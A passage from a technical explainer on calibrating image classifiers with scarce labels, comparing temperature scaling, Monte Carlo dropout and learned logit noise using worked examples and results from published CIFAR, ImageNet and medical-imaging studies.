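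$$T = \frac{4.6}{\ln\bigl(a/(1-a)\bigr)}$$

| Right answers out of 20 | Chance of this result | Fitted temperature | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 11% | 5.4 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 22% | 3.3 | 0.80 |
| 18 | 14% | 2.1 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 1% | 0 | 1.00 |

The corrected confidence typically differs from the true accuracy by about 0.07, compared with 0.19 before the correction. The fit increases the error only if the network classifies 12 or fewer of the 20 calibration images correctly, or all 20, which happens about 4% of the time. So even 20 images are useful when a network is this overconfident. If its confidence were 0.84 instead, the original error would be only 0.04, and the fit would reduce it only when exactly 16 answers were right.

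The last row of the table shows the logit-growth problem recurring in the calibration set. If all 20 answers are right, raising the confidence always lowers the NLL, so the best temperature is 0. A network with 95% accuracy would get all 20 right 36% of the time. An easy safeguard is to restrict the temperature search, for example by ruling out values below 1 for a network that has fitted its training set perfectly.

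In real networks, the logits differ from image to image, which makes a small calibration set even less reliable. With two classes, the derivative above weights the difference between each image's confidence and outcome by the distance between its two logits. One mistake made with near certainty can therefore affect the temperature more than several made with low confidence.

*Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) measured ECE with larger calibration sets. A compact vision transformer on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 0.011 with a temperature fitted on 5,000 images and 0.024 with one fitted on 250. If the extra error keeps growing in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, ECE would be about 0.05 with 20 images, close to the result of the simple calculation. ECE rose more for two corrections that are more flexible than a single temperature, reaching about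 0.035 with 250 images.

Twenty images are enough to fit about one parameter reliably. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits and has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. On CIFAR-100, it raised the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%, even with 5,000 calibration images. Even for ten classes, it would have 110 parameters.

### Other ways to divide 200 labels

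A larger calibration set gives a more accurate temperature, but the gain slows down quickly. In the two-class example with 80% accuracy, the trade-off looks like this:

| Split | Training images | Calibration images | Typical miss in the corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 190 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 90/10 | 180 | 20 | 0.07 |
| 80/20 | 160 | 40 | 0.05 |
| 50/50 | 100 | 100 | 0.03 |

The table holds accuracy fixed, although a network trained on 100 images would usually be less accurate than one trained on 180. Changing the temperature cannot recover that lost accuracy, which is a reason to keep the calibration set small. The best split depends on how much additional training images would still improve accuracy at that size, so 90/10 is more a convention than an optimum. Bornschein and colleagues used a 50/50 split for five network designs on CIFAR-10.

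They also used the calibration images to choose the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With only 20 images, one prediction changes the measured accuracy by five percentage points, so such choices become close to guesswork. With a single image per class, the images can't be split into training and calibration sets that both cover every class.

Cross-validation would let the clinic use all 200 labelled scans both to train the network and to fit the temperature. The clinic could divide the scans into five groups of 40 and train five networks, each on four of the groups. Each network then computes logits for the group left out of its training. The clinic fits one temperature to the held-out logits for all 200 scans, then trains a new network on all 200 and uses that temperature with it. In the two-class example, the typical miss would be about 0.02. With so few images,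 training six networks instead of one takes little extra computation.

The temperature was fitted to networks trained on 160 scans, but the final network was trained on 200. It is probably a little more accurate, and its logits may be on a different scale. Keeping the number of training steps the same should limit the mismatch, but the clinic can't check this without more labels. The calibrated log-likelihood avoids this problem only by using labels from the test set.

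### What one temperature leaves wrong

A temperature above 1 lowers every confidence, so it can't correct both confidences that are too high and confidences that are too low. Zhao and colleagues produced both errors in one network by giving random labels to 30% of the training images in half the CIFAR-100 classes. The network became underconfident on the noisy classes, with a confidence of 0.63 and an accuracy of 0.69, but slightly overconfident on the clean ones. In the same experiment on CIFAR-10, a single temperature lowered the ECE from 6.5% to 3.7%, while a separate temperature for each predicted class lowered it to 1.2%.

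Unequal class sizes cause a similar problem. When half the CIFAR-100 classes had only about 25 training images each, a single temperature improved calibration for the large classes but worsened it for the small ones. In a clinical dataset, the small classes may well be the rare diseases.

Separate temperatures are hard to afford when labels are scarce. Twenty calibration images spread over ten predicted classes leave two for each temperature. Zhao and colleagues proved that the error from fitting separate temperatures grows roughly as $\sqrt{K/n}$ for $K$ classes of similar size, compared with about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a shared one. (These are only growth rates. At 20 images, the guarantee itself is empty, because it allows an error above the largest possible loss.)

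Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, predict a different temperature for each image, since confidence should be raised for some images and lowered for others. This improved the ECE on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. But the model that predicts the temperatures also has to learn from labelled images, and it has many more parameters to learn than a single temperature.

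A temperature also suits only images like those in the calibration set. Xie and colleagues note that corrections fitted after training perform poorly when new images come from a different source. If a hospital replaces its scanner, accuracy may fall, but the temperature will still be the one fitted to the old scanner's images.

### The baseline for other methods

Despite these limits, softmax with a temperature is the baseline that more elaborate methods should beat. It needs one network, one pass per image and one extra number. Beating uncorrected softmax is much weaker evidence that a method is useful, because a temperature alone often removes most of softmax's calibration error.

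The comparison has to give every method the same number of labelled images. If another method needs no calibration set, it should train on all 200 images, while the baseline trains on 180 and fits its temperature on 20. If that method has settings to choose, such as a dropout rate, the images used to choose them count towards its 200.

When comparing plain softmax with another method, it also helps to fit a temperature to the other method. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) compared many networks and found almost no correlation between their ECE before temperature scaling and their ECE after it. A method that looks better calibrated at first may therefore have no advantage once both methods have a fitted temperature.

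Recent studies don't always include temperature scaling as a baseline. Xie and colleagues propose a training method that keeps the network's predictions close to those from the early stage of training, when it is well calibrated. The method lowered the ECE of their ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 3.4% to 0.5% without reducing accuracy. Their main comparison covers eleven other calibration methods but not temperature scaling, although they could have fitted a temperature on the held-out images they used to choose the early stage.

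## Monte Carlo dropout: averaging many randomly thinned networks

Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) in its basic form needs no calibration set, unlike temperature scaling, which uses labelled images that could have trained the network. It runs one trained network many times on the same image, each time with different units randomly switched off, and averages the resulting probabilities. *Distance-Based Learning from Errors for Confidence Calibration* (Xing, Arık and colleagues, 2019) attributes its wide use to the minor changes it requires to ordinary training. MC dropout often reduces overconfidence, but the size of the reduction depends on its settings, and choosing them well requires labelled images.

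### Dropout in training and in prediction

Dropout was originally a way to reduce overfitting. At each training step, it draws a random mask of zeros and ones for a layer. Each unit gets a zero with probability $r$, the dropout rate, which removes its output for that step. Dropout then divides the surviving outputs by $1-r$ to keep the layer's average output the same. At a rate of 0.2, for example, outputs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 1.25, 2.5, 0 and 5 if the mask removes the third unit. The network then computes its loss and adjusts its weights as usual. Since any unit may be missing, the network tends to spread information over several units.

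In ordinary prediction, dropout is off and the image passes once through the full network. MC dropout leaves it on:

1. Draw a new mask for every dropout layer.
2. Run the image through the thinned network and apply the softmax.
3. Repeat both steps until there are $S$ sets of probabilities.
4. Average the probabilities of each class.
5. Predict the class with the highest average, and use that average as the confidence.

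With $\mathbf{z}^{(s)}$ for the logits from pass $s$, the average probability of class $k$ is

$$\bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \text{softmax}\bigl(\mathbf{z}^{(s)}\bigr)_k$$

(Many papers write $T$ for the number of passes, but here $T$ is the temperature.)

### The Bayesian argument

Gal and Ghahramani, who proposed the method in 2016, justified it as approximate Bayesian inference. A Bayesian classifier doesn't commit to one setting of the weights. It gives every possible setting $w$ a probability based on the training data $D$, called the posterior, and averages the predictions of all settings:

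$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

If half the plausible settings classify the hairless cat from the earlier example as a cat and half as a dog, the average is close to 0.5, as it should be.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Variational inference therefore replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w)$ and brings $q$ as close to the posterior as its form allows. Measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the closest $q$ is the one that minimises

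$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\bigl[-\ln p(D \mid w)\bigr] + \text{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr)$$

The first term is the training loss, averaged over weights drawn from $q$. The second is a penalty that grows as $q$ moves further from the prior $p(w)$, the distribution we assign to the weights before seeing any data.

Dropout fits this scheme if $q$ is the distribution of weights that the random masks produce. Drawing a mask then draws weights from $q$, so the ordinary dropout loss is a random estimate of the first term. With a normal prior and a fixed dropout rate, the second term is roughly equivalent to weight decay. Training with dropout and weight decay therefore approximately minimises $\mathcal{L}$, and averaging predictions over masks approximates the integral.

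The argument yields a good $q$ only among distributions of this form, which is very restrictive. Weights in the true posterior can take many values and depend on one another, whereas dropout either keeps a unit with its learned weights or removes it, independently of the other units. The theory also requires dropout throughout the network and a weight decay that matches the prior, the dropout rate and the number of training images, but people usually choose these settings for accuracy. Valdenegro-Toro points out in the 2026 lecture notes that variational inference leaves the quality of the approximation unknown.

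### Splitting the entropy

Suppose three passes give a retinal photograph probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.30 of being healthy, with the rest on diseased. The average is 0.73, the same as if every pass had given 0.73, so the average alone doesn't show whether the passes agree.

Entropy can distinguish these cases. The entropy of a list of probabilities is $H(\mathbf{p}) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is 0 when one class has probability 1 and 0.69 nats when two classes have probability 0.5 each. The three passes have entropies of 0.06, 0.33 and 0.61 nats.

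| | Passes at 0.99, 0.90 and 0.30 | All passes at 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average (total) | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Average entropy of the passes | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Difference (disagreement) | 0.25 | 0 |

As a formula:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{\mathbf{p}})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H\bigl(\mathbf{p}^{(s)}\bigr)}_{\text{average}} + \underbrace{H(\bar{\mathbf{p}}) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H\bigl(\mathbf{p}^{(s)}\bigr)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

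The disagreement can't be negative, because the entropy of the averaged probabilities is never lower than the average entropy of the individual passes. The disagreement is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. Researchers often treat the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, although that interpretation is questionable. With a single pass the disagreement is always 0, and with only a few passes it is too low on average.

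A measure of what a network doesn't know should be a good guide to which images to label next. Zhang, Dalca and Sabuncu (2019), in *Confidence Calibration for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Structured Dropout*, tested disagreement this way on CIFAR-10. They started with 2,000 labelled images and added 1,000 at a time, up to 10,000, choosing the most uncertain ones. Total entropy and low average confidence both seemed to work better than disagreement.

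The ECE, the NLL and the Brier score depend only on the averaged probabilities, so they are identical for the two cases in the table. Testing whether the disagreement is useful requires another measure, such as how well it ranks errors.

### Why averaging tends to lower confidence

The confidence of the averaged prediction can never exceed the average confidence of the individual passes. In the example, the first two passes predict the same class with confidences of 0.99 and 0.90, while the third predicts diseased with a confidence of 0.70. The mean of these confidences is 0.86, but the averaged prediction has a confidence of only 0.73 because the third pass gives the class predicted by the first two a probability of 0.30.

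Confidence usually also falls relative to the full network with dropout off. Suppose the full network's logits differ by 3, which gives a confidence of 0.95, and three passes have differences of 1, 3 and 5. Their probabilities are 0.73, 0.95 and 0.99, with an average of 0.89. The softmax flattens out near 1, so increasing the difference by 2 adds only 0.04, while decreasing it by 2 costs 0.22. (Removing units can also shift the average logits, so confidence doesn't have to fall on every image.)

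Whether averaging helps depends on the network's accuracy. If answers of this kind are right 85% of the time, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04. If they are right 98% of the time, the network was already slightly underconfident, and the gap grows from 0.03 to 0.09. Fitting a temperature checks which case applies, but averaging does not.

MC dropout does have one potential advantage over a single temperature, which is that it lowers confidence most on images where the passes disagree. Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit with an identity for averaged predictions:

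$$(y-\bar{p})^2 = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\bigl(y-p^{(s)}\bigr)^2 - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\bigl(p^{(s)}-\bar{p}\bigr)^2$$

Here $p^{(s)}$ is the probability of healthy in pass $s$, and $y$ is 1 if the retina is healthy. In the example with a healthy retina, the average squared error of the passes is 0.167 and their spread is 0.094, so the averaged prediction has a squared error of 0.167 − 0.094 = 0.073. For a given average error, the averaged prediction has a lower squared error when the passes differ more.

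Zhang and colleagues conclude that more diverse passes should improve calibration. The identity alone doesn't establish this, because a lower squared error can come from better refinement instead. The identity also compares the average with the individual thinned networks, each of which may be worse than the full network.

### Settings that decide the result

A higher dropout rate makes the passes differ more, but it also makes each pass's prediction worse. Zhang and colleagues tested rates in steps of 0.05 and chose 0.35 for SVHN and 0.2 for both CIFAR datasets because those rates gave the best NLL. Higher rates could improve calibration further on the CIFAR datasets, but accuracy and NLL became much worse.

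The location of the dropout layers determines which parts of the network can vary between passes. If dropout is applied only near the output, every pass uses the same image features, so the predictions can differ only because of how those features are classified. A practical advantage is that the features have to be computed only once per image.

In convolutional layers, whose filters scan the image for local patterns, neighbouring outputs are highly correlated, so removing single outputs loses little information and leaves the passes too similar. Zhang and colleagues tried removing larger pieces instead. On CIFAR-100, ECE was 9.3% with ordinary MC dropout, 3.6% when they dropped entire channels (the complete output of one filter), and 3.1% when they dropped entire blocks of layers. Both alternatives were also slightly more accurate.

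More passes reduce the random error in the average. In the three-pass example, the probabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.37, so their average has a standard error of 0.22. With 30 passes and the same spread, the standard error would be 0.07. Studies typically use 10 to 30 passes, which requires 10 to 30 times the computation of a single pass if dropout is used throughout the network. But extra passes only bring the result closer to the average over all masks, which can itself be miscalibrated.

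A comparison of Monte Carlo dropout with softmax depends on how the softmax network was trained. Training with dropout can change a network's accuracy and confidence even if it predicts with a single pass. To isolate the effect of averaging, a study should train one network with dropout, then compare its single-pass predictions with dropout off to its averaged predictions with dropout on. Comparing the averaged predictions to those of a separate network trained without dropout measures the effect of the whole method.

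### Lower calibration error on CIFAR

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers on full-sized training sets from SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The MC dropout networks had a dropout layer before every convolutional layer and made 30 passes.

| | Accuracy, softmax → MC dropout | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.7% → 96.7% | 0.289 → 0.131 | 3.2% → 1.0% |
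| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% → 93.3% | 0.333 → 0.212 | 4.5% → 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.6% → 74.7% | 1.42 → 1.15 | 15.7% → 9.3% |

With MC dropout, the ECE fell on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 the NLL improved by 36% although accuracy was slightly lower, so better accuracy can't explain the gain. The Brier score improved by only 7%. Since the NLL penalises near-certain mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does, this suggests that MC dropout mainly made the network less confident in its worst mistakes.

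However, the softmax networks had dropout only before their last layer, at a rate of 0.1. The differences in the table therefore reflect both averaging and training with more dropout. On SVHN, where accuracy rose by one percentage point, the extra dropout during training probably accounts for part of the improvement.

The experiment also has no temperature-scaled baseline. Zhang and colleagues held out 5,000 validation images on each CIFAR dataset. Guo and colleagues used the same number to fit a temperature, which left an ECE of 1.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 9.3% for ordinary MC dropout. The networks and training differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to prefer MC dropout when that many labels are available.

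In another experiment, MC dropout improved calibration but reduced accuracy. Dhuliawala, Sachan and Allen (2023), in *Variational Classification*, tested it on a 50-layer ResNet with a dropout rate of 0.2 and ten passes. On CIFAR-10, the ECE fell from 3.8% to 3.3% and accuracy from 93.7% to 92.7%. On CIFAR-100, the ECE fell from 8.7% to 1.4% and accuracy from 73.2% to 70.1%.

If both CIFAR-100 classifiers were overconfident in every bin, mean confidence fell from about 81.9% to about 71.5%, a drop of 10.4 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 3.1 points. This brings confidence closer to accuracy, but the classifier makes about three more mistakes per 100 images. Temperature scaling could have lowered the confidence without adding mistakes.

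### Worse ranking of errors on ImageNet

MC dropout can improve calibration without getting better at identifying mistakes. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested eleven pretrained ImageNet networks with dropout off and then with 30 dropout passes. Each network kept the same weights in both tests, so differences in training can't explain the results.

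The AUROC for separating right from wrong answers fell for all eleven networks. The smallest drop was from 86.9% to 86.1%, and the largest was from 86.2% to 83.9%. Accuracy also fell for every network, though by no more than about 0.2 percentage points.

Galil and colleagues ranked the softmax predictions by their highest probability but the MC dropout predictions by total entropy, so some of the drop may come from switching to entropy. The two scores give the same order when there are two classes, but can differ greatly when there are 1,000. For example, a prediction with a top probability of 0.6 has an entropy of 0.67 if the remaining 0.4 is on one class, but 2.52 if it is spread evenly over 100 classes. Ranking the averaged predictions by their highest probability would have shown whether the switch contributed to the drop, and would also have allowed them to measure the ECE.

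These results count against the common practice of running dropout passes and referring the images with the highest entropy. The retinal study by Leibig and colleagues showed that referral by dropout uncertainty beat random referral, but referral by plain softmax confidence usually does too. Galil and colleagues report that MC dropout performed well on a different task, detecting images from classes absent from training.

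### Brain scans and an underconfident softmax

*Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (Sharma, 2026) describes a case in which there was no overconfidence for averaging to correct. Sharma adapted two pretrained networks, a vision transformer and a 50-layer ResNet, to classify brain MRI scans as one of three tumour types or no tumour. Each network was trained on 4,979 images, and the training was repeated with five random seeds. Dropout was active only in the final classification layers, at a rate of 0.3, and each prediction was the average of 20 passes.

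| | Vision transformer | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with MC dropout | 96.2% | 96.4% |
| ECE, softmax | 0.066 | 0.072 |
| ECE, MC dropout | 0.070 | 0.074 |
| ECE, softmax with temperature | 0.020 | 0.016 |

Both networks were underconfident. A likely cause is label smoothing, which replaces the training targets of 1 and 0 with less extreme values. With four classes and the strength Sharma used, standard label smoothing sets the target to 0.925 for the true class and 0.025 for each of the others. A network that reproduced these targets exactly would have a confidence of 0.925 on every image, below its accuracy of about 0.96.

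The fitted temperature averaged 0.62, which multiplies the logits by about 1.6 and raises the confidence. Averaging over dropout masks usually lowers confidence, which is consistent with the slightly higher ECE under MC dropout. The increase is too small to show real harm, but the results are inconsistent with Sharma's statement that either averaging or a temperature restores calibration. Only the temperature did, and fitting it required 1,109 validation images. Sharma didn't fit a temperature to the averaged predictions, so the study doesn't show which method is better after correction.

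Sharma also used the total entropy to decide which scans to refer. Referring the most uncertain 5% caught about half of the errors and raised accuracy on the remaining scans to 98.0% for both networks. A perfect ranking would have caught all of the errors. Sharma did not compare this with referral by softmax confidence, so the result doesn't show that the dropout passes were necessary.

The data also limit what the study can show about new patients. Nearly half of the 7,200 images belonged to groups of near-duplicates, and an early version of the project that split the images at random reached 98.9% accuracy. Sharma then kept each group within one part of the data. But the dataset doesn't identify patients, so different scans of the same person may still appear in both the training and test sets. That could make the confidence look more reliable than it would be in a hospital.

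### Does disagreement reflect a lack of data?

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as training images are added and should be larger for unfamiliar images. A serious objection to MC dropout is that the spread between passes depends largely on the dropout rate, so it need not behave in either of these ways.

The mechanism is visible in a single layer. Suppose the next layer adds up the outputs $x_j$ with weights $w_j$. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) give the mean and variance of this sum under dropout:

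$$\text{mean} = \sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{r}{1-r}\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2$$

If 25 units contribute equally, the standard deviation is 10% of the mean at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 20% at a rate of 0.5. The formula doesn't include the number of training images, so more images can reduce the spread only by changing the weights, for example by distributing the information over more units.

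Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, looked for the missing behaviour in a simple curve-fitting problem. They trained models on 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a known curve, leaving a gap in the middle. They compared MC dropout at a rate of 0.15 with two Bayesian methods: a Gaussian process, which defines a probability distribution directly over curves, and a small Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled from an approximate posterior.

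Both Bayesian methods became more uncertain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the spread of MC dropout's predictions stayed nearly constant everywhere. In a two-dimensional version, a dropout network trained on 10,000 points made large errors in a region without training data, yet its spread there was no larger than elsewhere. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starting points gave a more sensible pattern, because those networks differed most where data were missing. This amounts to a deep ensemble and requires training several networks.

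These were regression problems, where the network predicts a number, and classification can behave differently. In toy examples from the lecture notes, Valdenegro-Toro found that more training data reduced MC dropout's uncertainty in classification but left it about the same in regression.

The softmax may explain this. Suppose the difference between two logits varies by 20% from pass to pass. If the average difference is 2, typical confidences range from 0.83 to 0.92. If it is 10, they are all above 0.999. The passes agree more as the logits grow, even if the relative spread stays the same. More training data can enlarge the logits, but so can continued training on a small set that the network already fits perfectly. Agreement between passes is therefore weak evidence that the network has seen enough images.

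### Tuning the dropout rate

Defenders of MC dropout can reply that the dropout rate doesn't have to be fixed. In the variational loss, the data term grows with the number of training images but the penalty for departing from the prior does not, so if training could also adjust the rate, more data should favour a lower rate and less spread. In 2017, Gal, Hron and Kendall proposed a version that learns the rate during training by replacing the all-or-nothing masks with a continuous approximation.

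Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, automatically searched for good settings, including the dropout rate and the number of units, and added an entropy penalty to the loss. On a synthetic two-class problem with 1,000 points, ordinary MC dropout had an ECE of 7.2%. The new loss alone reduced it to 5.4%, and three search methods reduced it to between 3.4% and 3.7%. With noisier data, the ECE fell from 9.5% to between 4.5% and 8.2%, depending on the search method.

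This shows that the usual settings can be far from the best, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the dropout rate, since the searches changed several things at once. The test set was also probably small, since all the reported accuracies are multiples of 0.5%, as they would be with 200 test points. With that many points, the earlier approximation gives an expected ECE of about 3.3% even for a perfectly calibrated classifier with 96.5% accuracy in each of ten equally filled bins.

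Tuning the dropout rate can correct the overall amount of spread, but a single rate can't ensure that the spread is larger where training data are missing. Tuning also requires labelled images, which removes the method's main advantage over temperature scaling, and the network normally has to be retrained for each rate tested. Laves and colleagues suggest adjusting the rate on the calibration set after training, which takes less computation.

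### Adding a temperature to MC dropout

Since averaging can leave the confidence too high or too low, it makes sense to correct it with a temperature. Laves and colleagues divide the logits by the temperature in every pass, before the softmax and the averaging:

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \text{softmax}\bigl(\mathbf{z}^{(s)}/T\bigr)_k$$

The temperature $T$ is fitted on a calibration set as usual. Another option is to average the probabilities first and then apply the temperature to the logarithms of the averages.

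Applying the temperature before averaging gives a different result from applying it afterwards. With a temperature of 2, the passes at 0.99, 0.90 and 0.30 become 0.91, 0.75 and 0.40, which average 0.68. Averaging the original passes first gives 0.73, which the same temperature turns into 0.62. The best temperature for one order will therefore usually be wrong for the other.

Dividing the logits by a temperature before averaging can change the predicted class. If three passes give probabilities of 0.9975, 0.12 and 0.12 for healthy, the average is 0.41 and the prediction is diseased. At a temperature of 3, the probabilities become 0.88, 0.34 and 0.34, the average rises to 0.52, and the prediction changes to healthy. This happens because the first pass has a very large logit, whose size affects the average more when the softmax is less saturated. Laves and colleagues describe temperature scaling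 as leaving accuracy unaffected, but that is guaranteed only for a single pass or when the temperature is applied after averaging.

Their experiments used 25 passes and 5,000 calibration images. Instead of removing units completely, they added normally distributed noise with the same mean and variance as dropout at a rate of 0.2. The table gives their class-wise calibration error:

| | MC dropout | With temperature |
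|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 34-layer ResNet | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 121-layer DenseNet | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 101-layer ResNet | 20.5% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 169-layer DenseNet | 32.4% | 12.9% |

(These can't be values of the class-wise ECE defined earlier, which never exceeds 2% with 100 classes. They are apparently averages of a separate ECE for each class.)

The temperature reduced the error by more than half in three of the four cases and by nearly half in the other, so averaging alone had left much of the miscalibration in place. A more flexible correction, a small neural network applied to the logits, made the CIFAR-100 results worse than no correction. It reached 100% accuracy on the calibration images, a clear sign that it overfit even with 5,000 of them.

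Plain softmax needs the same correction before it is compared with Monte Carlo dropout. In the experiments by Ashukha and colleagues, this removed much of the difference between them.

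## The aleatoric baseline: letting the network learn its own logit noise

The logit-noise model adds random noise to the logits. The network learns how much to add for each image, whereas in Monte Carlo dropout a person sets the amount of randomness through the dropout rate. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) proposed this classifier to capture aleatoric uncertainty, the noise or ambiguity in the images and their labels. They recommended it mainly for large datasets and favoured modelling epistemic uncertainty when training data are sparse, so having few labels is a hard case for this method.

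### Two outputs per class

An ordinary classifier has one output per class, the logit. The logit-noise model has two, a mean $f_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$, and computes both from the same image features. A prediction takes four steps:

1. Run the image through the network once to get $f_k$ and $\sigma_k$ for every class.
2. Draw $S$ sets of random numbers $\varepsilon_k^{(s)}$ from a standard normal distribution.
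3. Multiply each random number by $\sigma_k$ and add it to $f_k$, which gives $S$ sets of noisy logits.
4. Apply the softmax to each set and average the probabilities.

As formulas, with $y$ for the true class:

$$z_k^{(s)} = f_k + \sigma_k\,\varepsilon_k^{(s)}, \qquad \bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\text{softmax}\bigl(\mathbf{z}^{(s)}\bigr)_k, \qquad \text{loss} = -\ln \bar{p}_y$$

(The loss Kendall and Gal printed lacks the minus sign.) The network learns $\sigma_k$ from the class labels alone, so nobody has to label the images with their noise level. The method also takes little computation because only the random draws repeat, whereas 50 dropout passes often made Kendall and Gal's predictions about 50 times slower.

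The method depends on the loss taking the logarithm after averaging. The ordinary loss $-\ln \text{softmax}(\mathbf{z})_y$ is a convex function of the logits, so noise with a mean of 0 can never lower its average, and training on that average would push every $\sigma_k$ towards 0. With the logarithm of the average, noise can lower the loss on images that the network gets wrong.

### What the noise does to one image

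Suppose two classes have mean logits that differ by 3, which gives a confidence of 0.95 without noise. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 2.1 on each logit gives the gap a standard deviation of 3. This lowers the average confidence to 0.81, for the same reason that averaging over dropout passes tends to lower confidence.

For a gap with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, a common approximation is

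$$\text{confidence} \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/c}}, \qquad c = \sqrt{1+\frac{\pi s^2}{8}}$$

With $s = 3$, $c$ is 2.1 and the formula gives 0.80. The noise therefore acts much like a temperature of 2.1 for this one image. The match is good only for moderate gaps. At a gap of 10, a temperature of 2.1 would lower the confidence to 0.991, but the noise lowers it only to 0.9975.

A plain softmax would also give 0.81 if the network reduced the gap to 1.42. Since the noise doesn't allow any new probabilities, its benefit must come from how it changes training. The table shows the loss on this image and the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the mean gap, which determines how strongly the image affects the weight updates.

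| | No noise | Noise of 3 on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the label agrees with the prediction | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Loss if the label disagrees | 3.05 | 1.64 |
| Derivative if the label agrees | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Derivative if the label disagrees | 0.95 | 0.41 |

The noise raises the loss by 0.17 when the label agrees with the prediction and lowers it by 1.41 when the label disagrees, so it reduces the average loss once more than about 11% of the labels on such images disagree. It also more than halves the gradient from a disagreeing label, so one mislabelled photograph distorts the weights less. Kendall and Gal call this learned loss attenuation.

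They took the idea from regression, where the network predicts a number. There the loss on one example is

$$\frac{(y-f)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2$$

A larger $\sigma$ shrinks the first term but increases the second. The loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the squared error. The classification loss has no separate penalty term for $\sigma$, but noise still raises the loss on images that the network classifies correctly, because it lowers the probability of the correct label.

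The discount also works differently in a classifier. Englesson, Mehrpanah and Azizpour (2023) derived its gradient in *Logistic-Normal Likelihoods for Heteroscedastic Label Noise* and found that each noise draw counts in proportion to the probability it gives the labelled class, so if the label is wrong, the draws that happen to support it count most. The network can then lower its loss by adding noise that makes the wrong label more plausible, which isn't quite the same as ignoring the image.

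With three or more classes, the noise can change which class is predicted, which temperature scaling can never do. Logits of 1, 0 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.58. Extremely strong noise on the second logit alone would give that class the highest logit in about half the draws, so its average probability would be about 0.5 and the first class's would fall to 0.37.

### A tuned temperature and correlated noise

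In *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise*, Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2020) model a label as the class with the highest score after random noise is added to every class's score. If the noise follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, with the same spread for every class, the probability of each label is exactly the softmax of the original scores. A plain softmax classifier therefore already includes noise implicitly, with the same spread for every class and every image.

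With normal noise of varying size there is no such formula, and a hard choice of the highest score has no useful derivative. Collier and colleagues therefore replace the hard choice with a softmax of the noisy scores divided by a temperature $\tau$. Lowering $\tau$ brings the softmax closer to the hard choice but makes the training gradients more erratic. Kendall and Gal's classifier is the special case $\tau = 1$. Unlike the temperature $T$ in temperature scaling, $\tau$ is used during training, so it affects the weights and the accuracy.

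The best $\tau$ was 10 for CIFAR-10 with its original labels and 3 after they had corrupted the labels of six classes, at rates from 10% to 60%. In both cases they trained on 40,000 images, repeated the training 25 times and measured:

| | ECE, original labels | ECE, corrupted labels | ECE, corrupted labels, after temperature scaling | NLL, corrupted labels, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
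| Plain softmax | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.030 | 1.124 |
| Logit noise, $\tau = 1$ | 0.054 | 0.050 | 0.026 | 1.112 |
| Logit noise, tuned $\tau$ | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.022 | 1.086 |

Kendall and Gal's version had a slightly higher ECE than plain softmax on both sets of labels, including the corrupted ones it should suit best. Tuning $\tau$ removed this disadvantage. On the corrupted labels, however, temperature scaling brought plain softmax's ECE to 0.030, lower than that of either noise model without scaling. With temperature scaling applied to every method, the noise models were slightly ahead. Some of their advantage in NLL comes from better accuracy, which was 85.9% on clean test labels for the tuned version and 84.3% for plain softmax.

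Tuning the temperature took 18 training runs, one for each candidate value, and 10,000 held-out images to choose between them. A clinic with 200 labelled scans could do the training runs, but it wouldn't have enough images to make the choice this way.

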